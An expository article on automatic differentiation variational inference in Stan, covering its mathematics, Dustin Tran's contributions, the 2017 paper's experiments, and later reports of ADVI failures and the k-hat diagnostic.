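# Dustin Tran and automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI) in Stan

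## Bayesian inference in Stan before ADVI, and how Tran joined the work

Automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI) is an algorithm for approximate Bayesian inference. A user writes a statistical model as a short program and supplies a dataset, and the algorithm returns an approximate probability distribution over the model's unknown quantities without the user deriving any mathematics. The fullest account is *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference*, a 2017 journal article by Alp Kucukelbir, Dustin Tran, Rajesh Ranganath, Andrew Gelman and David Blei. ADVI is part of Stan, a probabilistic programming system, meaning software that derives the inference from a model written as a program. Tran joined Stan's developers in 2015 and completed a doctorate at Columbia University in 2020 with Blei as adviser, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Dustin Tran*.

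### The posterior, and why it is hard to compute

Suppose a help desk receives 2, 0 and 1 calls in three successive hours, and someone wants to know the underlying hourly rate θ. A Bayesian model of this has two parts. The prior p(θ) expresses what one believes about the rate before seeing any counts, and the likelihood p(x | θ) gives the probability of the counts x at each possible rate. Kucukelbir and colleagues use a model of this form as their running example. Its likelihood is a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts, and its prior is a Weibull distribution, which covers the positive numbers, with shape 1.5 and scale 1. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives the joint density p(x, θ). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution of the unknown once the data are taken into account:

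p(θ | x) = p(x, θ) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x, θ) dθ

The numerator is easy to compute. For these three counts, it is proportional to θ^3.5 · exp(−3θ − θ^1.5). The denominator p(x), which statisticians call the evidence, is harder because it is an integral with no simple closed form. With one unknown, a computer can still approximate it by adding up the curve at a hundred grid points. With ten unknowns, the same grid would need 10^20 points, and one of the regressions the ADVI team used to test the algorithm has 145 dimensions.

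Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the integral by drawing samples. In its basic form, the chain starts at some value of θ, proposes a move, and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the joint densities at the two points, in which the evidence cancels. After enough moves, the visited values follow the posterior, so their average estimates the posterior mean and their spread estimates the uncertainty about θ. Successive draws depend on one another, so a thousand of them usually carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

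Stan's default method is the no-U-turn sampler (NUTS), a refined form of MCMC developed by Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman. NUTS uses the gradient of the log density to simulate the path of a particle, and ends each path when it starts to double back. This produces long, useful moves with little manual tuning. However, every step along a path requires a new gradient, which normally sums a term for each data point. A chain of 2,000 draws with 30 steps per draw therefore passes over the whole dataset 60,000 times.

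Slow sampling was the practical argument for a faster method. In *ADVI for beginner questions*, a 2015 thread on the Stan users' mailing list, Weber described a differential-equation model that needed almost three days of sampling per chain. ADVI finished it in 20 to 30 minutes, though Weber had not yet checked the answers closely. In *Automatic Variational Inference in Stan* (2015), the conference paper that introduced ADVI, Kucukelbir, Ranganath and colleagues judged that MCMC could not complete an analysis of 250,000 images.

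### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. It searches a family of simple distributions q(θ), each specified by a few numbers, for the one closest to the posterior p(θ | x). The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of the difference between log q(θ) and log p(θ | x). It is zero when q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. KL(q ‖ p) increases sharply when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, and increases less when q misses part of the posterior.

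As it stands the KL divergence is no easier to compute than the posterior, since it contains the posterior. Two lines of algebra get around this. Writing E for an average under q, and using p(θ | x) = p(x, θ) / p(x),

KL(q ‖ p) = E[log q(θ)] − E[log p(θ | x)]

= log p(x) − { E[log p(x, θ)] − E[log q(θ)] }

The quantity in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, any change in q that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The ELBO is a lower bound because the KL divergence is never negative, so by the same identity the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). Computing it requires only the joint density, which the modeller has already written down.

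For the help desk, let q range over the log-normal distributions, those whose logarithm is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Working out the averages by hand gives

ELBO = 4.5μ + log σ − 3·exp(μ + σ²/2) − exp(1.5μ + 1.125σ²) + constant

The maximum lies near μ = −0.12 and σ = 0.44, which corresponds to a rate with mean 0.98 and standard deviation 0.45. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives 0.98 and 0.43. The approximation is good here, but it took a derivation specific to this model. The last exponential term comes from the Weibull prior, and a different prior would require a different term, which might have no formula.

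### Conjugacy, and the labour of deriving algorithms by hand

The classical solution was to choose models for which the formulas exist. If the help desk's prior is a Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, then after N counts with sum S the posterior is also a Gamma, with shape a + S and rate b + N, so no integration is needed. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate to the likelihood. Conjugacy is easy to misjudge. In the June preprint of *Automatic Variational Inference in Stan*, Kucukelbir, Ranganath and colleagues (2015) gave their Poisson example an exponential prior and called the model nonconjugate, but an exponential distribution is a Gamma with shape 1, so the posterior has a closed form. The conference version uses a Weibull prior instead.

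Models with many unknowns are rarely conjugate as a whole. Some are conditionally conjugate, meaning that each unknown has a conjugate form when all the others are held fixed. Older variational algorithms used this to update one factor of q at a time with a closed-form rule. For other models, an expert had to choose a family of distributions whose values respected the model's constraints (a rate cannot be negative), work out or approximate the averages in the ELBO, pick an optimization scheme, and then program and debug it. The result worked for only one model. Applied statisticians routinely change a prior after looking at a first fit, and such a change could invalidate much of the derivation.

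By 2015 several groups had eased these limits. The Infer.NET system automated variational inference for conditionally conjugate models. In 2014 Ranganath, Sean Gerrish and Blei published a black-box method that needs no model-specific derivation, but its gradient estimates could be very noisy.

### What Stan already supplied

Stan lacked a variational method, but its developers had already built most of what one would need in order to support its sampler, NUTS. NUTS needs the gradient of the log joint density for whatever model a user writes. Stan computes it by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every elementary operation in the program, so nobody has to write a formula for the derivative. NUTS also works best when every unknown can take any real value, so Stan keeps a library of transformations that map constrained unknowns into unconstrained space, together with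 the correction each mapping makes to the density. In the help desk example, the user declares θ with a lower bound of zero and Stan works with log θ. The library also covers intervals, ordered vectors, sets of proportions that sum to one, and covariance matrices.

Stan's automatic differentiation computes the gradients an optimizer needs. Its transformations remove the constraints on a model's parameters, so a single family of Gaussians can be used for every model in the class. The remaining step was to use both tools to estimate the ELBO's gradient and maximize the ELBO by gradient ascent.

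Stan's developers were already considering variational methods by December 2013, when Hoffman, Betancourt and others (2013) discussed a recent variational paper in *stochastic linear regression based VB*, a thread on the developers' list, with Blei copied in. Michael Betancourt thought the core of the paper's method was a Monte Carlo estimate from a single sample, and the ADVI experiments later used single-sample estimates too. But the release announcement *Stan 2.5, now with MATLAB, Julia, and ODEs* (2014) described a manual with chapters on sampling, optimization and diagnosis, and listed the Laplace method, a different approximation that fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak, among the near-term plans.

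### Who did what

Kucukelbir, Ranganath, Gelman and Blei wrote the conference paper. Tran appears only in the acknowledgments, thanked for comments along with Bruno Jacobs and the reviewers. The software came out before the conference. *Stan 2.7 (CRAN, variational inference, and much much more)* (2015), dated 9 July, welcomes Kucukelbir to the team as the person "who brings you variational inference".

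Tran was involved within days of that release, if not earlier. On 17 July Tran was answering Weber's questions about ADVI and using "we" for the people developing it. The release notes kept by Stan (2022) for the next version, released on 8 September, list Tran as a new team member who "helps make variational inference a reality". A developer list from the same month places Tran at Harvard and gives Tran and Kucukelbir the same entry, "variational inference, C++". So Tran wrote code for the project, or at least the other developers credited Tran with doing so, months before becoming an author.

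Tran, by then at Columbia, became an author on the work with the preprint *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference* (Kucukelbir, Tran and colleagues, 2016), posted on 3 March 2016. Tran is second of five authors, and the order is the same in the journal version, which was submitted that month, revised in August and published in January 2017.

The 2016 preprint is much larger than the conference paper, *Automatic Variational Inference in Stan*, and has ten example models instead of five. Some of the additions respond to the referees' comments. In the reviews NeurIPS published, the referees praised the conference paper warmly, but one saw "little technical contribution" alongside a great deal of engineering and regretted that the method could not represent correlations in the posterior. Another doubted that single-sample gradients could be accurate enough and asked for an example in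 which readers could see the right answer for themselves. In their reply, the authors mentioned that they were preparing a journal version. The table lists the main additions and what is known of their earlier history.

| Addition in the 2016 preprint | In the 2015 conference paper and its preprint | Earlier trace |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rank ADVI, which fits a Gaussian with correlations between unknowns | Mean-field ADVI only, with no correlations | In Stan 2.7, July 2015 |
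| Step-size rule with a weighted memory of past gradients, a decay over time, and a search for the overall scale | Memory of the last ten gradients, scale fixed at 0.1 | Search proposed by Tran in July 2015; "better adaptation" in Stan 2.9, December 2015 |
| Accuracy of both versions on three simulated problems | None | Authors' reply to referees mentions a similar study, omitted |
| Noise of the gradient estimates, compared with the 2014 black-box method | None | Same reply mentions a similar plot, omitted |
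| Effect of the choice of transformation | None | None known |
| Case study of 1.7 million taxi trips in Porto | Largest dataset 250,000 images | None known |

This comparison shows what the enlarged team added between the two papers, and the third column shows why it should not be read as a record of what Tran did alone. Full-rank ADVI is the most visible new feature in the 2016 paper, but it was in the released software two months before Stan's developers listed Tran as a member. He may have contributed to it informally, but the release notes don't settle whether he did. The accuracy and gradient studies also had precursors in work the four original authors had done by the summer of 2015.

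The step-size search is the strongest evidence of a personal contribution by Tran, though it too appears to have been joint work with Alp Kucukelbir. In the thread that Weber began, Tran suggested running ADVI on a subset of the data at several scales, keeping the fastest, and building this into Stan "when I or Alp have time". The 2016 preprint describes almost exactly that procedure. Messages in Kucukelbir (2015), *ADVI status*, show that a version was already running in the development code by early December 2015. In a later thread, *Could Stan have a gradient-descent optimizer?*, someone who appears to be Tran called the tuning something "Alp and I tried to address".

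The acknowledgments in the journal article list colleagues and funders but not each author's contribution, and Stan's notes for version 2.9 list six issue numbers for the improvements to ADVI's adaptation but no names. Only circumstantial evidence links Tran to the transformation study. Tran was lead author of a 2016 paper that used a Gaussian process to learn the best transformation from data, and Kucukelbir and colleagues cite it as a way to overcome the limits they found in their study.

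## How ADVI works and what the 2017 paper showed

For every model, ADVI transforms the unknowns into unconstrained space, approximates their posterior there with a Gaussian, and rewrites the ELBO so that automatic differentiation can compute its gradient. It then improves the Gaussian in many small steps, each based on a random estimate of that gradient.

### The models ADVI can fit

ADVI applies to differentiable models, in which every unknown is continuous and the log joint density has a gradient with respect to the unknowns wherever the prior is positive. The data can still be discrete, like the help desk's counts. Kucukelbir and colleagues also assume that the likelihood never rules out a value the prior allows. They give generalized linear models, matrix factorization, Gaussian processes and linear dynamical systems as examples of differentiable models.

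Discrete unknowns need extra work. In a mixture model that sorts images into K clusters, each image has an unknown cluster label. Summing over the possible labels removes it:

p(image) = Σₖ πₖ · p(image | cluster k)

Summing over the discrete cluster assignments in a mixture model leaves only the cluster proportions πₖ and the clusters' own parameters, which are continuous. In Stan, the user writes this sum into the program. For some models, the sum has too many terms to compute. An Ising model, a grid of interacting two-state variables, has 2^100 configurations with 100 sites. ADVI can't handle such models, or Dirichlet process mixtures with no cap on the number of clusters.

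Applied to ADVI, "black-box" means that nobody derives anything specific to the model, though the algorithm still needs the model's gradient. The 2014 method of Ranganath, Gerrish and Blei evaluates the log joint density but differentiates only the approximation, so it can handle discrete unknowns. Later authors use the term for both approaches. *Black Box Variational Inference with a Deterministic Objective* (2023), for example, calls ADVI a particularly popular instance of black-box variational inference.

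### A Gaussian in unconstrained space

Let T be the transformation that takes the unknowns θ to unconstrained values ζ = T(θ). The joint density in the new space is

p(x, ζ) = p(x, T⁻¹(ζ)) · |det J(ζ)|

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹. The determinant corrects for stretching. With ζ = log θ it equals exp(ζ), so near ζ = 2 an interval of width 0.01 covers rates spanning about 0.074, and the density on the log scale must be 7.4 times higher to hold the same probability. For an unknown confined to an interval, Stan's *Constraint Transforms* gives a scaled log-odds function in place of the logarithm.

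In this space ADVI fits one of two Gaussians. Mean-field ADVI gives each of the K unknowns its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, with no correlations between unknowns. It stores ω = log σ so that no step can produce a negative standard deviation. Full-rank ADVI fits a complete covariance matrix, written as LLᵀ with L lower-triangular, which keeps the covariance valid whatever values the entries of L take. Its number of parameters grows much faster with K. For 145 unknowns, mean-field ADVI optimizes 290 numbers and full-rank ADVI optimizes 10,730.

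Mapping the approximation back through T⁻¹ generally makes it non-Gaussian. For the help desk's rate, the result is log-normal, the same family that required a hand derivation earlier.

### From the ELBO to a noisy gradient

In unconstrained space the objective is

ELBO = E[log p(x, T⁻¹(ζ)) + log |det J(ζ)|] + entropy of q

with the average taken over q. Differentiating this directly is awkward, because changing μ or ω changes the distribution over which the average runs. ADVI therefore writes ζ = μ + exp(ω)·z for mean-field, or ζ = μ + Lz for full-rank, where z is a standard Gaussian. The average now runs over a distribution that never changes, and the derivative can move inside it. If g(ζ) is the gradient of the expression in square brackets, the three gradients are

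with respect to μ: E[g(ζ)]

with respect to ω: E[g(ζ) · z · exp(ω)] + 1

with respect to L: E[g(ζ)zᵀ] + (L⁻¹)ᵀ

The last term in the second and third lines comes from the entropy, which has a simple formula for any Gaussian. Kucukelbir and colleagues credit this change of variables, now usually called the reparameterization trick, to Kingma and Welling and to Rezende and colleagues, who had both published it by 2014. ADVI's contribution was to combine it with Stan's transformations and automatic differentiation, so that it worked on models that were new to the software.

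The averages have no formula, so ADVI estimates them by drawing M values of z (M = 1 by default) and averaging the results. The estimate is correct on average for any M, and its standard error falls in proportion to 1/√M.

Each parameter k then moves by its estimated gradient gₖ times a step size of its own. At iteration i,

step size = η · i^(−1/2 + ε) / (1 + √sₖ)

sₖ = 0.1·gₖ² + 0.9·(previous sₖ), starting from sₖ = gₖ²

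The running average sₖ shortens the steps of parameters whose gradients have been large. The power of i shrinks all steps over time, which stops the parameters from bouncing around the maximum. The scale η comes from a search over 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. In the paper, the search uses a subset of the data and picks the value that converges fastest. Stan instead appears to keep the value with the best ELBO after a short run, according to users who read its code and discussed it in the Stan forum thread *Does ADVI stepsize choice have the same problem with its stopping rule?* According to Stan's *Variational Inference*, the program stops when the mean or median change in the ELBO over a recent window falls below a tolerance.

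The printed step-size rule has a slip in its exponent, so it lacks the convergence guarantee claimed for it. Convergence theory requires the step sizes to sum to infinity and their squares to sum to a finite number. Kucukelbir and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁶ and state that this meets the conditions, but the squares then shrink like i^(−1 + 2ε), whose sum is infinite. The exponent should have been −1/2 − ε, though the difference has no practical effect with so small an ε.

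### One iteration by hand

Suppose the help desk has data for one hour only, with x = 2 calls. Including the Jacobian term, the log joint density and its slope are

log p(x, ζ) = 3.5ζ − exp(ζ) − exp(1.5ζ) + constant

g(ζ) = 3.5 − exp(ζ) − 1.5·exp(1.5ζ)

The count contributes 2 of the 3.5, the Weibull prior 0.5, and the Jacobian 1. The example starts with μ = 0 and ω = 0, so σ = 1, and uses a random draw of z = 0.5 and a step scale of η = 1.

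1. The draw gives ζ = 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, a rate of 1.65 calls an hour.
2. The slope there is 3.5 − 1.6487 − 3.1755 = −1.324.
3. The gradient estimate is −1.324 for μ, and −1.324 × 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 0.338 for ω.
4. The step sizes are 1/(1 + 1.324) = 0.430 and 1/(1 + 0.338) = 0.747.
5. The new values are μ = −0.570 and ω = 0.253, so σ rises to 1.29.

The exact gradients for this small model at the starting point are −2.77 for μ and −7.58 for ω, so the single draw gave the wrong sign for ω and widened a Gaussian that was already too wide. About 39% of draws would give the same wrong sign. The best-fitting Gaussian has μ near 0.11 and σ near 0.46, and ADVI reaches it only because the errors average out over many iterations. The step-size rule limits the effect of a bad draw, because on the first iteration a parameter moves by g/(1 + |g|), which is always less than 1 in magnitude.

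### How accurate the two versions were

The first accuracy test in the paper uses a model whose exact posterior is known. Kucukelbir and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian with strongly correlated coordinates and estimated its mean, which has a Gaussian posterior. Both versions of ADVI found the correct posterior mean. Full-rank ADVI also reproduced the true posterior variances of 0.28 and 0.31, while mean-field ADVI returned 0.13 and 0.14.

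The shortfall follows from the KL divergence. Let the posterior have variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation r, and let the mean-field variances be v₁ and v₂. Once the means agree,

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ [ v₁/(s₁²(1 − r²)) + v₂/(s₂²(1 − r²)) − log v₁ − log v₂ ] + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives v₁ = s₁²(1 − r²). This is the variance the first unknown would have if the second were known exactly, so mean-field ADVI gives a conditional variance instead of the total variance the user wants. The ratio 0.13/0.28 implies a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.73. At a correlation of 0.95, the reported variance would be about a tenth of the true one.

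The same thing happens in higher dimensions. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that if the unknowns are correlated, an uncorrelated approximation that matches the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix must understate at least one variance. Mean-field ADVI matches this diagonal when the posterior is Gaussian. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) shows that entropy, an overall measure of spread, can hide the problem, because as the number of unknowns grows, the entropy gap per unknown can approach zero even while every variance is too low by a constant factor.

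Two further tests compared ADVI with NUTS. In a logistic regression with ten coefficients and 1,000 simulated observations, the posterior means agreed, but mean-field ADVI understated most of the variances and full-rank ADVI came closer. The second test modelled an asset's changing volatility over 500 time steps, with each value depending on the one before. Here mean-field ADVI got the posterior means wrong as well, with the largest error where neighbouring volatilities were most correlated, while full-rank ADVI matched NUTS.

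Based on these tests, Kucukelbir and colleagues recommend full-rank ADVI to anyone who needs variances or covariances, but warn that it can be "prohibitively slow" on large data. For prediction, they suggest starting with mean-field because good predictions depend mostly on accurate posterior means, though the volatility model in their paper is an exception.

### Gradient noise and the choice of transformation

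Using one draw per iteration is practical only if the gradient estimates are not too noisy. The paper compares ADVI's estimator with the one from the 2014 black-box method, which multiplies the derivative of log q by the value of the log joint density (minus log q) and never uses the log joint density's slope. That value can be very large when there are many data points, and multiplying it by a random factor with mean zero produces noise that the slope does not contain. Kucukelbir and colleagues recomputed both gradients ten thousand times for a one-dimensional Gamma posterior and did a similar calculation for a 100-dimensional nonlinear regression. ADVI's gradient had lower variance in both cases, and in the regression it remained lower even after they applied a noise-reducing correction to the older method.

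Xu, Quiroz and colleagues (2018), in *Variance reduction properties of the reparameterization trick*, later proved that the reparameterization gradient has lower variance than the score-function gradient for a mean-field Gaussian and a quadratic log joint density. That is an idealized case, and having lower variance than a very noisy estimator does not by itself make one draw enough. The direct evidence for using one draw (M = 1) comes from two regressions in which one draw and ten draws reached the same predictive score, but one draw reached it sooner.

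Another experiment compared two choices of the transformation T for a positive unknown θ, log(θ) and log(exp(θ) − 1). The second is almost a straight line for large θ. The paper fits three Gamma distributions with each transformation. The table gives the remaining KL divergence, where lower is better.

| Posterior (shape, rate) | log θ | log(exp(θ) − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 2) | 0.081 | 0.016 |
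| Gamma(2.5, 4.2) | 0.033 | 0.0036 |
| Gamma(10, 10) | 0.0085 | 0.00077 |

The second transformation is between 5 and 11 times better, but Stan uses the first. A perfect transformation exists for any single unknown. It maps each value to its cumulative posterior probability and then to the matching point of a standard Gaussian, but computing it requires the posterior, which is what ADVI is meant to approximate. Users of released Stan therefore get whatever approximation its built-in library of transformations implies. Version 2.37 changed the transformation for sets of proportions that sum to one, so the same model can produce a different ADVI fit than in earlier versions.

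### Speed, and what the speed tests measured

The remaining experiments time mean-field ADVI against NUTS and its less automatic parent, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

| Model | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 250 predictors, half of them irrelevant | 10,000 simulated points | All methods reached the same score |
| Hierarchical logistic regression, 145 predictors | 10,000 responses to a 1988 US election poll | All methods reached the same score |
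| Matrix factorization with Gamma priors | 1,956 video frames of a face | ADVI about ten times faster than NUTS |
| Matrix factorization with Dirichlet and exponential priors | The same frames | NUTS struggled |
| Gaussian mixture, 10 clusters | 1,000 images | ADVI quickly found a good solution; NUTS struggled |
| Gaussian mixture, 30 clusters | 250,000 images, 10,000 of them held out | ADVI took about two hours; NUTS could not run |

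For the full image collection, ADVI used a random subset of the data, called a minibatch, at each iteration. If a minibatch contains B of the N data points, multiplying their log likelihood by N/B gives an unbiased estimate of the full log likelihood. Minibatches of 500 or more images worked well, and smaller ones led to worse solutions.

The largest case study covers all 1.7 million trips made in a year by the 442 taxis of Porto. Kucukelbir and colleagues first resampled every trip to 50 map positions, or 100 numbers. They then fitted a Bayesian form of principal component analysis to 10,000 randomly chosen trips, which took about an hour and reduced the 100 dimensions to 11. Only the last stage, a mixture model with 30 clusters, used all 1.7 million trips, and it finished in under half an hour. When they revised the model to account for trip duration, the new clusters separated short trips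 over Porto's two older central bridges from longer trips over the two newer ones on the ring of highways. The revision took less than two hours. This is good evidence that ADVI makes it easy to try one model after another. It is weaker evidence of how ADVI compares with sampling, because NUTS failed to produce useful draws for the principal component analysis within an hour, about as long as ADVI took.

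The head-to-head comparisons scored each method by the probability it assigned to held-out data, which is a weak test of the posterior's accuracy. Suppose we estimate an unknown mean from 10,000 measurements with noise variance 1. The posterior variance of the mean is about 0.0001, and the variance of a prediction for a new measurement is 1.0001. An approximation that halves the posterior variance reduces the predictive variance only to 1.00005, a change no held-out score would detect. Mean-field ADVI could therefore match NUTS on every predictive test and still give intervals for the mean that are far too narrow. The paper checks posteriors directly, but only on simulated problems with at most 1,000 observations, and it gives no timings for full-rank ADVI. None of its experiments shows that ADVI is both much faster than NUTS and accurate about uncertainty.

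### The subsampling code that Stan never released

The two largest examples depended on minibatches, a feature that was never included in a Stan release. In the forum thread *Streaming data with ADVI (minibatch)*, Stan developer Bob Carpenter explained that Kucukelbir had "hacked the underlying C++ for the paper" and that the developers never connected the change to the modelling language or interfaces. Stan's *Variational Inference using ADVI* lists no option for minibatch size.

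Some users found the minibatch code on a development branch. In a mailing-list thread begun by Li (2016), *How well does stan fit LDA model now?*, Vivek Kulkarni reported using it to fit a topic model, which describes each document as a mix of topics, to 100,000 documents. The program reported convergence, but the estimated topic proportions were almost uniform. Carpenter replied that he hadn't known users could access the minibatch code. Tran had already explained in the same thread that Stan was slow on such models because it doesn't distinguish unknowns shared by the whole dataset from those belonging to a single document, so it includes all of them in every iteration. With ten topics, Kulkarni's documents would have had about 900,000 free topic proportions.

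The example program printed in the paper would not have helped anyone reproduce the image result, because it scales the likelihood incorrectly. According to the paper's text, the likelihood should be multiplied by N/B, the number of training images divided by the minibatch size, which is 240,000/500 = 480. The journal version's program multiplies by B/N, the inverse. The preprint's program only adds the logarithm of that fraction to the total, a constant that has no effect on the gradient. The experiments ran on modified C++ code that may have handled the scaling elsewhere, so the errors in the printed programs don't mean that the published results are wrong.

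Other systems did offer subsampling. *API and Documentation* for Edward, the library Tran built next, describes it for several algorithms. Yang (2026), in *GSoC 2026 · Week 1*, describes a project to extend minibatch ADVI in PyMC to datasets too large for memory.

### "Nothing else"

According to the abstract, the scientist supplies "a probabilistic model and a dataset, nothing else". ADVI does derive the inference algorithm from these alone, but users must still sum out any discrete unknowns and choose between mean-field and full-rank. To choose, they need to know whether they care about uncertainty and whether their unknowns are likely to be correlated. Stan uses mean-field by default.

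Kucukelbir and colleagues were more careful in the journal version than in the preprint, though they reported the same results. They removed the 2016 abstract's description of ADVI as "available for immediate use" and softened a statement that automated MCMC "is too slow for many real-world applications" to "can be too slow". Most usefully, they added a recommendation to study ADVI's accuracy on every new model with "fake data" checks, in which the user simulates data from known parameter values and sees whether the fitted posterior recovers them.

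Each time ADVI runs from the command line, Stan prints a notice that the procedure "has not been thoroughly tested and may be unstable or buggy". In the forum thread *Stan Variational Inference Deprecation and Documentation*, a developer called the method "notoriously unstable", especially as Stan configures it.

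## Where ADVI failed, and the attempts to diagnose and repair it

### Early reports from users

Users began to report wrong answers within days of ADVI's release in July 2015. On the differential-equation model that had been so slow to sample, ADVI took Weber three hours with the default step scale of 0.1 and 20 minutes with half that value. ADVI's estimates looked similar to the MCMC results at first glance, but Weber remembered the output at the default scale as garbage. Weber asked how anyone without an MCMC result could know that ADVI had worked.

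Tran replied that the step scale should in theory affect only the speed. Different answers meant that a run had not fully converged or had found a different local optimum, and Tran thought convergence was easy to check by watching the changes in the ELBO. Tran advised raising the scale if progress was slow at the start, and lowering it if a run improved quickly and then took too long to settle.

Another user in the thread, Janne Sinkkonen, had a hierarchical model with over 7,000 parameters. Mean-field ADVI took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with four to seven days for MCMC. It got the means roughly right, but not always the variances. Full-rank ADVI seemed to need about as much computing time as a single MCMC chain. Bob Carpenter explained that the developers had labelled ADVI "experimental" because they did not know when it would work well or how best to tune it.

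That December, in the thread Kucukelbir had started, Stan developer Ben Goodrich compared posterior means from NUTS and both versions of ADVI on 115 of Stan's example models. The means agreed on more models than before the new step-size search, but where mean-field ADVI was far off, full-rank ADVI was not noticeably better. In a regression on the size of mesquite bushes, the coefficient of canopy height was 3.60 under MCMC, 2.15 under mean-field ADVI and 0.03 under full-rank ADVI. Goodrich then rewrote the regression using uncorrelated combinations of the predictors, and mean-field ADVI gave 3.49 and full-rank ADVI 3.66. The posterior of such a regression is close to Gaussian, so a good full-rank approximation also existed for the original regression, but the optimizer had failed to find it.

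In *ADVI and Rats example*, King (2016) reported a larger error on a textbook model of the growth of 30 rats. NUTS estimated the first rat's typical weight at 240 grams, with a standard deviation of 2.6. ADVI estimated it at 11 grams, with a standard deviation of 18, and met its convergence criterion after 700 iterations. Twenty more runs from random starting points gave similarly wrong estimates. King then fixed the step scale at 5, made the stopping tolerance a thousand times stricter and allowed up to a million iterations. The estimate rose to 240 grams, and the ELBO rose from about −1,040 to about −500.

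Tran blamed the automatic choice of step scale and called the case a sign that black-box variational inference "needs a better convergence diagnostic". This differed from the advice to Weber six months earlier. Kucukelbir agreed that the convergence was false.

The published step-size rule shows how this can happen. With a step scale of 1 and a steady gradient, a parameter moves by less than 1/√i at iteration i, however large the gradient. The total distance after n iterations is then less than about 2√n, or about 50 units after 700 iterations. A parameter that starts near zero and should end at 240 would need more than 14,000 iterations, and Stan's default limit is 10,000. If the weights were in hundreds of grams, the target would be 2.4, which is easy to reach. King's larger steps could have covered the full distance in several hundred iterations, but the run still improved very slowly,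 so distance was not the only obstacle. Carpenter asked in the same thread whether ADVI really did no rescaling of parameters, which would be "a killer for a lot of models". Tran answered that the adaptive step sizes were an attempt at this, but only a rough one.

On 26 August 2016, in a message in *Could Stan have a gradient-descent optimizer?*, Tran wrote about the tuning built with Kucukelbir: "I don't think it succeeded too much in terms of robustness". That month, the team also revised the ADVI paper for the journal.

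Andrew Gelman, another of ADVI's authors, wrote more bluntly in a June 2018 blog post that ADVI had solved some large problems very fast, but "in lots of examples, ADVI gave really bad answers". Some of the worst failures occurred when parameters were far from unit scale, as in the rats model. Gelman also suspected that academic incentives favoured working on new problems over making old methods work.

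### Measuring the error with k-hat

Gelman's post introduced a paper on how to detect such failures. The ELBO cannot do this alone, because nobody knows its upper limit, log p(x). An ELBO of −1,040 could belong to an excellent approximation or a terrible one. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed a measure called k-hat, which a user can compute after any variational fit:

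1. Draw S values of the unknowns from the fitted approximation q.
2. For each draw, compute the importance ratio r = p(x, θ)/q(θ). It is large where q gives too little probability to a region the posterior favours.
3. Take the largest ratios, S/5 or 3√S of them, whichever is fewer. For 1,000 draws this is about 95.
4. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to these ratios. Its estimated shape parameter is k-hat.

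The unknown p(x) multiplies every ratio by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the shape. A Pareto distribution with shape k has finite moments only up to order 1/k, so the ratios have finite variance when k is below 0.5. In that range, Yao and colleagues consider q close to the posterior. Between 0.5 and 0.7, they call q imperfect but useful. In both cases they recommend smoothing the largest ratios and using the ratios as weights to correct the estimates. Above 0.7, the correction converges too slowly to help, and they advise tuning the fit or switching to MCMC.

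A Gaussian example shows what these numbers mean. Suppose the posterior has two unknowns with variance 1 and correlation r, so that the best mean-field approximation gives each a variance of 1 − r². The average of the a-th power of the ratio is then proportional to the integral of

exp{ −(ζ₁² + ζ₂² − 2arζ₁ζ₂) / (2(1 − r²)) }

which is finite only when a·|r| < 1. The theoretical k is therefore |r|, the size of the correlation. In the two-dimensional test in the ADVI paper, the correlation was about 0.73, so mean-field ADVI would land just above the threshold.

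Yao and colleagues applied k-hat to mean-field ADVI in Stan.

| Model | Condition | k-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 10,000 observations, 100 predictors | Stopping tolerance 0.00001 | 0.61 |
| The same regression | Stan's default tolerance, 0.01 | 4.4 |
| Eight schools | Usual form | 1.0 |
| Eight schools | Rewritten | 0.64 |
| Leukemia classification, 72 observations, 7,129 predictors | Horseshoe prior | 9.8 |

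In the regression, ADVI clearly stopped too early. A stricter tolerance made the fit usable without any change to the model or the Gaussian family. NUTS took 2,300 seconds on this problem, while the longest ADVI runs took about a minute, so ADVI can be both fast and reasonably accurate when the posterior suits it and the run is long enough.

ADVI has a different problem with the eight-schools model, which estimates the effect of a coaching programme in each of eight schools. The model assumes that the effects θⱼ vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ. When τ is small the effects must lie close together, and when τ is large they can spread out, so the posterior is shaped like a funnel, which no Gaussian can match. ADVI overestimated τ and with it the variance of all eight effects, whereas mean-field approximations usually underestimate variance. Writing θⱼ = μ + τ·θⱼ* and treating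 the standardized effects θⱼ* as the unknowns removes much of the dependence between the unknown effects and τ.

In the leukemia model, a horseshoe prior pulls most coefficients towards zero but lets a few stay large. Some coefficients have posteriors with two peaks, and ADVI found only one of them. ADVI took a few minutes, compared with hours for MCMC, but its k-hat of 9.8 means the result was far from the posterior.

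ADVI also failed because of poor optimization, which is a separate problem from stopping early or using a variational family that doesn't fit the posterior. The clearest example is the mesquite regression, where full-rank ADVI did worse than mean-field ADVI even though a full-rank Gaussian suited the posterior. In the rats model, King changed the step scale and the tolerance together, so the effect of bad steps can't be separated from that of stopping early.

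### Good estimates from a poor approximation

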